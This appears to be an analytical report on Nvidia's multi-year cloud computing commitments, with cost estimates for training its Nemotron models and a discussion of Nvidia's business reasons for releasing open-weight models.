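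Under these terms, the commitment differs from a research budget because it varies with other customers' demand for GPUs. When demand is strong, providers sell more capacity to others, which lowers Nvidia's bill but leaves it fewer rented computers for its models. Nvidia has to pay for more capacity when demand is weak, whether or not its researchers need it. Nvidia wrote in November 2025 that only "some" of the capacity was open to such changes, but did not say how much. A team planning to train a large model on thousands of GPUs for several months would presumably want capacity that providers cannot sell to others.

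### How the total has changed

Nvidia's cloud commitment was about $9 billion or $10 billion in April 2025, based on the figures in 张's article. The totals Nvidia reported in November show that it more than doubled in the quarter from July to October.

| End of quarter | Cloud commitment | Change over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2025 | $12.6 billion | – |
| 26 October 2025 | $26.0 billion | up $13.4 billion |
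| 25 January 2026 | $27.0 billion | up $1.0 billion |
| 26 April 2026 | $30 billion | up $3 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | $29 billion | down $1 billion |

The April 2026 figure, from Nvidia's 10-Q, is $2 billion higher than the one in 张's article. WIRED's number therefore dates from just after the largest increase in the series. The same reading of the previous quarter's filing would have produced a plan less than half the size.

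The total due fell by only $1 billion between April and July 2026, although the amount due in the rest of fiscal 2027 dropped from $6 billion to $3 billion, probably mainly because Nvidia paid a quarter's rent. New or extended agreements must therefore have added about $2 billion. Nvidia also moved some payments earlier. It expected to pay $8 billion in fiscal 2028, up from $7 billion in the April schedule, and only $1 billion after fiscal 2031.

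The evidence on cloud commitments for October 2026 is only indirect. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the results that Nvidia filed on 17 November, gives $390 billion for supply commitments but no cloud total. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, gives a total of $540 billion for all commitments to suppliers and customers. That leaves $150 billion for everything except supply, compared with $143 billion in July if Shilov's total covers the same categories and excludes guarantees. If so, a jump in cloud commitments like the one in autumn 2025 would have required a fall in leases, investments or some other category.

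### The dispute over circular revenue

Critics object that Nvidia pays companies that use the money to buy its chips, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports criticism of "circular deals" in which Nvidia invests in customers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds. The $70 billion in the headline is probably too high, because it appears to include $40.6 billion of marketable securities, which in Nvidia's accounts include government and corporate debt as well as shares. In the first half of fiscal 2026, Nvidia bought $14.1 billion of debt securities and only $1.2 billion of shares.

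The criticism applies differently to rental contracts, because Nvidia gets computing from them rather than shares in a chip buyer. If it needs the computers for Nemotron and pays the market price, renting them from a customer is not very different from a carmaker hiring vans from a company it sold them to. US accounting rules similarly let a seller treat a payment to its customer as an ordinary purchase if it receives a distinct service in return, but the seller must deduct from its revenue anything it pays above fair value.

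The AI cloud agreements are easier to criticize, because Nvidia pays under them mainly when nobody else wants the capacity. They are part of the more than $170 billion in The Information's headline, which Parekh breaks down into $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of investments in AI cloud companies. The $164.5 billion equals the sum of the $108.5 billion of guarantees, $36 billion of AI cloud agreements and $20 billion of leases for third parties in Nvidia's August filing. It excludes the $29 billion cloud line. The Information seems to have treated that line as ordinary research spending and counted only the promises that support customers.

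Nvidia says in its August filing that the AI cloud agreements give start-ups, model builders, research organizations and governments wider access to its equipment. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, calling demand for neoclouds "off the charts". If Huang was right, the providers will find other customers and Nvidia will rarely have to pay.

Colette Kress, the finance chief and now interim chief executive, has also stressed the limits of Nvidia's largest guarantee, which covers up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI data centre campus in Ohio. She said it takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). These conditions reduce the risk that Nvidia will pay for a project that never gets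 built. They don't address the complaint about circularity, because the campus will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively in exchange for the guarantee.

Nvidia can point out that the rent is small relative to its revenue. The $6 billion that it expected in November 2025 to pay cloud providers in fiscal 2027 is less than 3% of its fiscal 2026 revenue, and revenue has since grown much faster than the rent. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October 2026 quarter, and if the following quarter matches its forecast of about $130 billion, fiscal 2027 revenue will reach roughly $424 billion. The most that Nvidia expects to pay in any one year under the cloud line is $8 billion, or about 2% of that revenue. Including the AI cloud agreements raises the maximum to $15 billion, or about 3.5%. Even if the providers spent all of this on Nvidia chips, other money would still account for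 nearly all of Nvidia's revenue.

But annual rent understates the contracts' effect on sales, because Nvidia records the revenue from a chip sale at once and pays the rent over several years. In the three months to October 2025, Nvidia's cloud commitment grew by $13.4 billion, nearly a quarter of its $57.0 billion revenue that quarter. This comparison overstates the effect, because part of the rent pays for buildings and electricity, some providers would have bought the chips anyway, and they may have bought them in other quarters. The share of sales that depended on the contracts was probably well below a quarter, though nobody outside the company can calculate it.

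The more serious risk is that Nvidia's payments would rise just as its sales fell. In its August filing, Nvidia acknowledges that its support for customers could affect its results and depends on how those customers perform. Investors were already worried about these customers by October 2026. According to Parekh, shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds fell by 15% to 20% in a week that month, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%. If such companies could not find enough customers, they would order fewer chips and hold Nvidia to its rental promises. Nvidia would then have more computing for its own models than it had planned to pay for.

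## How much model training $26 billion could buy

At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour), $26 billion would buy roughly 10.4 billion GPU-hours. Nvidia's payment schedule covers about five and a quarter years, or 46,000 hours, so the money could keep about 226,000 GPUs running continuously over that period. Pretraining the largest Nemotron 3 model once would take less than a thousandth of those GPU-hours.

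### The price of a GPU-hour

Nvidia doesn't disclose what it pays per GPU, and market prices vary widely. In September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged roughly $6.88 to $14.24 per GPU-hour without a long contract, while specialist providers and marketplaces charged $1.99 to $6.79. IntuitionLabs also cites an index by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that priced the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, at $2.83 in February 2026. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the index as a weighted mean of prices from large clouds, specialist providers and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. $2.83 is a reasonable central price because the index includes contracts and the figure dates from the month before WIRED's article.

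The low and high prices come from the *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks 75 providers. In November 2026, the median on-demand price was $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, and $5.45 for the newest group, including Nvidia's B200.

| Case | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for $26 billion | GPUs running for 5¼ years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | $1.60 | 16.3 billion | 353,000 |
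| Round number | $2.50 | 10.4 billion | 226,000 |
| Central price | $2.83 | 9.2 billion | 200,000 |
| High price | $5.45 | 4.8 billion | 104,000 |

At the high price, the budget buys fewer but faster GPUs. A B200 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 104,000 of them could do the work of about 236,000 H100s. The central and high cases therefore differ mostly in the type of chip.

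Nvidia may well pay less than these market prices. It signed the contracts behind the $26 billion by October 2025, before rents rose in 2026, and customers who commit for several years usually get a discount. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% by May. Prices for the newest chips rose much faster. The investor Tunguz reported that the price of renting a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. A fixed-price contract would have protected Nvidia from that increase, unless the provider took the capacity back.

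### Estimating a training run

Researchers commonly estimate the arithmetic in a pretraining run with a simple formula:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two operations, a multiplication by the parameter and an addition to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with earlier ones in a long text.

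Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars by dividing the number of operations by the number a GPU completes in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. They use the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 989 trillion operations per second. GPUs never sustain their peak speed in training because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of peak speed, a share known as utilisation. At 25% utilisation, an H100 completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour.

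Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The model has about 12 billion active parameters, so the run took 6 × 12 billion × 25 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²⁴, operations. At 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour, that is about 2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.7 million at $2.83 each. Using the exact count of 12.7 billion active parameters would raise the estimate by 6%.

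Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), lists 20 trillion training tokens. Super was trained on more tokens, but Ultra's training run took almost four times as many operations.

| | Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 12 billion | 55 billion |
| Training tokens | 25 trillion | 20 trillion |
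| Operations | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| GPU-hours at 25% utilisation | 2.0 million | 7.4 million |
| Central cost ($2.83) | $5.7 million | $21 million |
| Low cost (35% utilisation, $1.60) | $2.3 million | $8.5 million |
| High cost (15% utilisation, $5.45) | $18 million | $67 million |
| Central cost as a share of $26 billion | 0.02% | 0.08% |

At the central price, $26 billion would pay for Ultra's pretraining about 1,240 times. If all 200,000 H100s in the central case could work on one model at 25% utilisation, they would finish Ultra's pretraining in about a day and a half. In practice, GPUs lose efficiency when so many have to share results.

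The high estimate is almost certainly too high, because it combines a new chip's price with an old chip's speed. Nvidia used Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for at least part of the work. Both reports mention GB200 systems for a late stage that trained the models to handle very long texts. On B200s at $5.45 an hour and 25% utilisation, training Ultra would cost about $18 million, a little less than the H100 estimate.

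Nvidia also did most of the arithmetic for both models in NVFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. Blackwell chips can work up to four times faster in four bits than in sixteen. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the paper that introduced the model family, reports that Nvidia kept some layers in more precise formats because they lost too much information in NVFP4. The speedup was therefore less than fourfold, but it probably brought the cost of Ultra's run below $18 million.

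### Computing outside the final run

These estimates cover one successful pretraining run per model, but Ultra's training diverged twice, meaning that the model's errors began to grow instead of shrinking. The first divergence, at around 8 trillion tokens, happened because a change meant to speed up training stored some running totals too imprecisely. Nvidia's engineers undid the change and restarted from an earlier saved copy. They never found the cause of the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. They went back to the copy from 15 trillion, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and decided to stop at 20 trillion. Each trillion tokens of repeated training would cost about $1 million at the central price.

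Experiments also use computing, but many are cheap. To study NVFP4, Nvidia trained copies of the small Nano model on a trillion tokens in different number formats. By the same formula, each copy would take about 1% of the arithmetic in Super's pretraining and cost about $57,000. Tests on a large model cost more. The engineers continued training a copy of Super in a more precise format for 1.6 trillion tokens, about 6% of the full run, and found no gain in accuracy. They estimate that averaging saved copies of the model to judge its progress could avoid test runs equivalent to 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pretraining computation.

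Another large use is synthetic data. For Ultra's later training, Nvidia collected 3.7 million worked answers to maths problems from versions of DeepSeek's V3.2 and 3.5 million coding solutions from an open-weight OpenAI model. The models generated more answers than this, because the engineers discarded many coding attempts that failed their checks.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. The model generates each attempt one token at a time, which leaves much of the GPUs' computing capacity unused, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation than for pretraining. Nvidia ran this stage for Super on thousands of GPUs. For Ultra, it also trained more than ten specialised versions of the model, for areas such as software engineering and web search, then trained the main model to imitate them. Neither report gives the GPU-hours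 for these stages, which could add substantially to the estimates above.

Once a developer has a large model, it can make smaller ones more cheaply. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3.5 Super to match a larger model's output over a trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). If the larger model was Ultra and it processed every token, this would have taken about a tenth of the computation used for Super's original pretraining. Most of that would have gone to running Ultra, because each token passes through its 55 billion active parameters even when Ultra isn't being trained.

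### How developers split their computing

Other companies' accounts give an idea of how much this extra work adds. Denain and Wu compared three developers' total spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models, including the later training stages.

| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
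| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published before going public. The shares for final training runs are much less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost is for a single video model, and without the company's video models its share falls to 12.2%. For OpenAI, Epoch AI counted only the runs that produced released versions, so the final-run share excludes trial runs in preparation for a large model.

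Super and Ultra together cost about $27 million in the central estimate. If they used between 9.6% and 22.6% of the computing for Nvidia's language models, the whole effort cost between $120 million and $280 million. The higher figure is less than 5% of the $6 billion that Nvidia expected to pay cloud providers in fiscal 2027. Combining the high cost estimate for both models with OpenAI's split gives about $900 million, or 15% of that $6 billion.

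These shares may not apply to Nvidia, which could run more experiments than MiniMax does, including tests of its own chips. But the gap is so large that models like Super and Ultra probably can't account for most of the $26 billion. The rest must go to other work covered by the same contracts, or to larger future models.

Nemotron 4 is the obvious candidate for a larger model. 박 reported in August 2026 that its top version would have around a trillion parameters or more and that Nvidia had not begun final training. Nvidia hasn't published the number of active parameters. If it were 100 billion, and Nvidia trained the model on 40 trillion tokens, pretraining would cost about $76 million at the central price, and the whole effort would cost perhaps $340 million to $800 million. That would be a big increase on Ultra but a small part of the contracts.

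### Other developers' budgets

Nvidia's $26 billion averages about $5 billion a year, which is 35 times what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year and 23 times what Z.ai spent. If Nvidia used only a tenth of the rented capacity for language models, it would spend more than both companies combined. Both Z.ai's figure and Nvidia's cloud figure exclude computers the companies own. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai is typical of all Chinese developers. Alibaba, for example, has its own cloud business and can probably spend far more.

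The average of $5 billion also matches what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, but OpenAI has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Those totals include inference, or running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and inference, which would put research at about $8 billion.

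Anthropic's spending has risen as fast. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of the 2026 expense went to research and development. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion on research computing in six months, nearly as much as Nvidia's average cloud rent for a year.

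These figures are expenses, while the $26 billion is a commitment, so Anthropic's commitments are a closer comparison. Parekh puts them at about $800 billion, including $161 billion of five-year leases for Google's AI chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total, which is still about twenty times the $29 billion that Nvidia had committed to cloud providers by July 2026. However, Anthropic needs much of its capacity to serve paying customers rather than to train models.

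Counting chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 615,000. At the central price, Nvidia could rent 200,000 H100s, about a third of SpaceXAI's total and less than an eighth of OpenAI's. That figure excludes Nvidia's own machines.

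### Whether the money could make Nvidia a frontier lab

WIRED suggested that the spending could turn Nvidia into a frontier lab, one of the few developers of the world's most capable models. The sum is large enough to make this plausible. If Nvidia spent all $6 billion of its fiscal 2027 rent on language models, and a tenth of that on final training runs, the resulting $600 million would cover about 29 runs the size of Ultra's. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final runs in 2024, including GPT-4.5's.

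But that was the frontier in 2024, and the leading developers have kept expanding. OpenAI plans to spend about three times as much in 2026 as it did in 2025, whereas the payments in Nvidia's November 2025 schedule stay at $6 billion for two years and then fall. Nvidia has signed more contracts since, but its cloud commitment grew by only about 12% between October 2025 and July 2026. To keep up with OpenAI in computing alone, Nvidia would need a much larger programme, with the rented computers only a small part of it.

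Nvidia may not need to match OpenAI's budget to catch up with its models. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn which methods work from the leaders and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Nvidia already benefits from other developers' work, having trained Ultra partly on text written by models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai. Learning from other developers' models makes it cheaper to approach their level, but probably helps much less in overtaking them.

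According to 박, Nvidia for now wants Nemotron 4 to compete with the best open models, not to beat the top closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That aim is narrower than the one WIRED described, and $26 billion looks like more than enough for it. Ultra already uses more active parameters per token than Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5, the Chinese models Nvidia compared it with, but 박 reports that it still trails the best Chinese open models. Nvidia's training data and methods are probably a bigger obstacle to catching them than its computing budget.

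## Why a chip company gives models away

Nvidia charges nothing for Nemotron, so any return on the models has to come from the rest of its business, which is mostly selling chips. In January 2026, Catanzaro rejected the idea that Nvidia publishes models out of charity, saying, "This is actually a business decision." He was speaking to Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*.

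Catanzaro said Nemotron is meant to help Nvidia work out what hardware to build and to help more companies use AI. The first purpose explains why Nvidia trains models, but not why it gives them away, since it could also learn from a model it kept private.

### Designing and testing hardware

Chips take years to design, so Nvidia has to guess how developers will be training models by the time a chip goes on sale. Catanzaro's examples of developers' choices include how many bits to use for each number and whether to use a mixture of experts. In a large mixture-of-experts model, the experts sit on different GPUs, and data for each token has to travel between them. If most developers choose that design, Nvidia needs to build faster connections between its chips.

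Nvidia can't learn all this by asking its customers. Catanzaro said companies such as Meta try to help, but that companies keep secret the most useful findings, which come from expensive experiments. Customers may also ignore a feature that Nvidia has built. Since the Ampere generation of 2020, its GPUs have had circuits for "sparse" networks, which save work by skipping some calculations. Catanzaro thinks developers use these circuits too little. By training its own models, Nvidia can find out whether such a feature is worth keeping.

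The four-bit NVFP4 number format is the clearest example of a model and a chip designed together. Most developers train in a more precise format and then compress the finished model, which makes it somewhat less accurate. Nvidia trained its larger models in four bits from the start because it knew Blackwell chips would have fast four-bit circuits, according to ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*, which draws on a later interview with Catanzaro. Publishing the results shows other developers that the method works and gives them a reason to buy chips that support it.

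Briski told WIRED that Nvidia also builds the models "to stretch our systems", including storage and networking. A long training run is a hard test because thousands of GPUs have to exchange results continually, so one slow connection can delay them all. A long run can also expose faults that a short test would miss. For example, Ultra's training first diverged only after about 8 trillion tokens.

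Catanzaro argues that Nvidia should release the models as well, because developers can easily fool themselves about a model that nobody else uses. Outside users find its weaknesses, and publishing keeps Nvidia's researchers in touch with the wider field. This is plausible, but Nvidia could get much of the same feedback by selling access to a closed model. The stronger reasons for giving the models away concern demand for chips.

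### Making the complement cheap

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. The software developer Joel Spolsky applied the idea to technology companies in a 2002 essay on his blog, Joel on Software, where he argued that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". Demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, so a company gains if it can push their price down to the "commodity price", the price that results when many competitors sell indistinguishable goods.

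Spolsky used this to explain why large public companies were paying programmers to write free software. *Laws of Tech*, a later essay on the same idea, includes the example of Microsoft's MS-DOS operating system. Competition between manufacturers made personal computers cheap, so more people bought them, which raised demand for MS-DOS.

AI models and chips are complements because models need chips to run. Suppose an insurer pays a closed developer $2 to process a thousand documents, of which $1 covers computing and $1 covers the developer's other costs and profit. If an equally good open-weight model needs the same computing, the insurer can process the documents for about $1. Nvidia sells more chips only if the lower price leads the insurer to process more documents or attracts companies that couldn't afford $2.

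Catanzaro emphasizes variety more than price. He compares AI to the internet, which hospitals and retailers could adapt to very different uses because its technology was open. His career began with a similar experiment in 2006, when Nvidia's chief scientist visited Berkeley to promote CUDA. Catanzaro, then a graduate student, spent about fifteen minutes rewriting part of a machine learning program with it, and the new version ran about two hundred times faster than his ordinary single-processor code. Nvidia did not know which students would make something important with CUDA, and the rest of the world took more than a decade to see its value. Catanzaro expects open models to follow a similar course.

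Lambert agrees that the complement argument suits Nvidia, and told Catanzaro that only companies like Nvidia had an obvious business model for open models. He has been more doubtful about Meta, which sells advertising rather than chips. In a March 2026 essay for the podcast *Interconnects*, Lambert wrote that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that Meta's complement argument for Llama was hard to put into practice.

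One obstacle is the shortage of computing. Lambert (2026) points out in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that companies running open-weight models for customers can charge large margins while chips are scarce. The insurer might then still pay nearly $2, with the savings going to whoever owns the GPUs. Nvidia may get some of that money through higher chip prices, but if it already sells every chip it can make, free models can't increase chip sales until production catches up.

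An efficient open model can also reduce the computing needed for each task. In January 2025, a DeepSeek model caused turmoil on the stock market because, according to The Decoder, it raised doubts about how much hardware developers needed. Nvidia designs Nemotron for efficiency too, although this could reduce demand for its chips. Catanzaro argues that "the fastest model is the smartest model", because developers use the savings to train on more data or let the model reason for longer. Nvidia's revenue has kept growing since the DeepSeek scare, though much of the demand for its chips comes from closed models.

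### Customers that design their own chips

Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business...*, reports that $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue for the quarter to July 2026 came from hyperscalers. The largest of these, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, also design their own AI chips. Lambert sees this as Nvidia's main financial reason to support open models. If a few companies do most of the world's AI computing, they can afford to replace Nvidia's chips with their own designs, and smaller companies can't.

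Open models could help Nvidia even if total demand for computing stayed the same. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to lease large numbers of Google's AI chips. If one of its customers switches from Claude to an open-weight model on rented Nvidia GPUs, some of the computing may move from Google's chips to Nvidia's. According to 鲍's summary of a Financial Times article, Nvidia invests in open-model start-ups for a similar reason, to widen its customer base and limit the power of OpenAI and Anthropic.

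In *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* (Interconnects, August 2026), Lambert contrasts Nvidia's approach with what Meta could do. If Meta released its strongest model as open weights, it would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic by giving away something close to what they sell. Nvidia also publishes training data and code because it wants many companies to be able to build models themselves, and each would need chips.

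Kress, the finance chief, told investors in August customers other than hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data centre business. She also said investors had put more than $400 billion of venture capital into AI in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that about 70% of such funding goes to computing.

These figures show strong demand outside the hyperscalers, but they are weak evidence about open models. Hyperscalers accounted for 55% of data centre revenue, about the same share as at the start of the year. The rest includes revenue from neoclouds, some of which rent their GPUs to developers of closed models, such as CoreWeave, which has supplied OpenAI. The venture capital total probably includes money for closed developers too.

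### Rival chips and Chinese models

Nvidia also hopes open models will keep developers on its hardware. The Decoder argues that people who use Nemotron stay within Nvidia's ecosystem because the company optimizes the models for its own GPUs. Much of the training software Nvidia publishes is also built around its GPUs, so developers who start from it have less work to do on Nvidia's chips than on those of a competitor such as AMD. Lambert told Catanzaro that research has the same effect, because new methods that researchers invent on Nvidia GPUs will usually work there first.

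But this advantage has limits, because anyone can download Nemotron, convert its parameters from NVFP4 to another number format, and adapt it for another company's chips. Nvidia has also moved to a standard open licence from the Linux Foundation to encourage free use. Catanzaro told Lambert that Nvidia welcomes competition, and conceded that growth in AI does not automatically bring Nvidia business.

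Nvidia warns in its annual report that open-source AI on competitors' platforms "could reduce demand for our products". The warning covers open models from any company, including Nvidia's own. Nvidia cannot prevent people from running its open models on other chips, but by publishing them it can try to make sure that some popular models run best on its GPUs.

Chinese open models make this more urgent, because Nvidia can sell very little in China. It made only about $60 million from licensed sales of its H20 chip in fiscal 2026. In February 2026 the US government let it ship small amounts of a better chip, the H200, to some Chinese customers, but by the time of its annual report Nvidia had earned nothing from those sales. This gives Chinese developers good reason to move to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If they design their models and software for Huawei chips first, others who use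 those models may switch to Huawei chips too.

In March 2026 it was unclear how far DeepSeek had moved from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. The Decoder cited a report that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on Huawei chips, and others that it was still training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite the export controls. According to reports from 2025, DeepSeek had tried to train on Huawei chips under government pressure but failed because of unstable performance and immature software. The Decoder expected any shift away from Nvidia to be strongest in China. Elsewhere, Nemotron is an alternative for companies that don't want a Chinese model, although in March few Western companies had adopted Chinese models widely.

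Nvidia's position on Chinese models suggests that it is more worried about Huawei's chips than about the models. In July 2026, Huang told Axios that the US should not ban Chinese open models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If Nvidia mainly wanted to protect its own Nemotron models, it should have welcomed a ban on their strongest open competitors. But a ban could reduce demand for Nvidia's GPUs, because US companies that use them to run Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen are still Nvidia customers.

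Two days after Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, Huang published an open letter in defence of open-weight models. According to Lichtenberg (2026), 25 companies signed it, including Microsoft and Palantir, and warned Washington against restricting the technology too much. The White House was then debating how to respond to Chinese models accused of copying American ones (Semafor, *Tech leaders back open-source AI*, 2026). Nvidia has a financial interest in the outcome.

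### How much Nvidia would have to sell

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 71.1% in fiscal 2026. To recover a given amount of spending, it needs extra sales equal to:

spending ÷ gross margin

For $26 billion, that is $26 billion ÷ 0.711, or about $36.6 billion, which is $7.3 billion a year over five years. The $26 billion also pays for other work, so the table includes two smaller hypothetical budgets for open models.

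| Spending on open models | Extra sales needed | Per year for five years | Share of fiscal 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion (all of it) | $36.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 3.4% |
| $13 billion (half) | $18.3 billion | $3.7 billion | 1.7% |
| $2.6 billion (a tenth) | $3.7 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.3% |

Even the largest annual amount is less than a week of sales at the rate of the October 2026 quarter, and about 1.7% of the revenue Nvidia is on course to report for fiscal 2027. The margin makes only a small difference. The $4.5 billion H20 charge lowered the fiscal 2026 margin, and at the previous year's 75.0%, Nvidia would need $34.7 billion in sales instead of $36.6 billion.

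Timing matters more. If the extra sales came three years after the spending and Nvidia wanted a return of 10% a year, those sales would need to total about $49 billion. CUDA's history suggests Nvidia might have to wait much longer than three years.

It is hard to tell which GPU sales result from Nvidia's free models. Suppose a bank buys $50 million of GPUs and runs Nemotron on them. If it would otherwise have bought the same GPUs to run Qwen, giving Nemotron away gained Nvidia no sales. If it would have used a closed model on Google's chips, the whole $50 million is extra. Nvidia can't easily tell these cases apart, and outsiders can't at all. ByteByteGo reports more than 100 million downloads for the Nemotron family, but many downloads lead to no purchase. Lambert notes that the most valuable uses of open models are on companies' private computers, where nobody can count them.

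The calculation also leaves out the benefit to chip design, which may be larger. If training its own models helped Nvidia avoid a design mistake that would have cost it 2% of its sales each year, the sales saved would alone recover the $26 billion in five years at fiscal 2027 revenue. The spending could easily pay for itself, but there is no public evidence that it has. Lambert, who accepts the $26 billion figure as reported, wrote in August that it was unclear whether the strategy would work.

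### Competing with customers

OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on large amounts of Nvidia hardware, but a free model that matched theirs would force them to cut prices. A senior figure at a Silicon Valley AI company told the Financial Times that Huang is in some sense "an enemy of the frontier labs", because he wants models to become a commodity so that Nvidia keeps the best position in the industry. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) includes the remark. The speaker was anonymous and may well work for a competitor, but the strategy they describe is close to Spolsky's advice.

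Nvidia denies that there is a conflict. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing," Huang said at GTC 2026. "It's proprietary and open." Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, which quotes him, argues that companies will combine several models for different jobs. Catanzaro praised the closed developers' models and told Lambert that Nvidia was putting more effort into open ones because closed ones were already doing well. He told ByteByteGo that Nvidia wants to support the ecosystem rather than compete with the companies building on it. That is more reassuring for a start-up that adapts Nemotron than for Anthropic, which sells its own models.

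So far the conflict is mostly potential. Nemotron probably takes little business from OpenAI or Anthropic, because it trails the best Chinese open models, which trail the best closed ones. Nvidia also profits when both companies grow and had agreed to invest in Anthropic, so it has little reason to want either to fail. It would benefit most if closed developers kept buying its chips while open models brought in new customers.

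OpenAI joined Google and Meta in supporting Huang's letter, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access*, but Semafor reported that Anthropic didn't sign. If Nemotron improves enough to take customers from closed developers, those developers could buy more chips from Google or Amazon, but they can't easily do without Nvidia's as long as chips are scarce.

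### Relying on one company

Many researchers have gained from Nvidia's interest in open models. Lambert told Catanzaro that Nemotron's datasets were among the few his team considered when it updated its training methods. He was especially grateful for the pretraining data, which few companies publish because of the legal risk. Catanzaro said that Nvidia had been "a little gun-shy" about such releases until it understood their benefits in 2025.

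Nvidia could change its mind about open models, as Meta did. In August 2026 Lambert predicted that open-source AI would depend increasingly on Nvidia's money. Within a few years, he predicted, either Nvidia would have to profit from open-source AI or another open developer would have to cover its own costs. He thought open models would most likely end up doing more specialized work, such as automating a company's repetitive tasks with its private data, while closed models kept the most valuable markets. Nvidia could still sell chips for that work, but it might have less reason to pay for very large open models.

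The risk became real on 12 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned and that Kress would be interim chief executive. Two days later Lambert called open models one of Huang's "more ambitious, founder-style bets" and wrote that the funding would very likely end. According to the Financial Times, Nvidia had been discussing deals with four start-ups, including the open-model developers Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, and it was unclear whether a new chief executive would continue them. One venture capitalist feared that far fewer companies would provide models if Nvidia became less generous.

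Huang was back within two weeks. Olson (2026), in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, a column of 24 November, treats his return as a setback for Anthropic, a closed developer, and Henriques (2026), in *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company*, also refers to him as chief executive. So Lambert's prediction never got a proper test. Lambert acknowledged that Nvidia's business reasons for supporting open models had not changed during those two weeks, yet he and others expected the support to shrink, evidently because they thought it depended on Huang personally as well as on Nvidia's interests.

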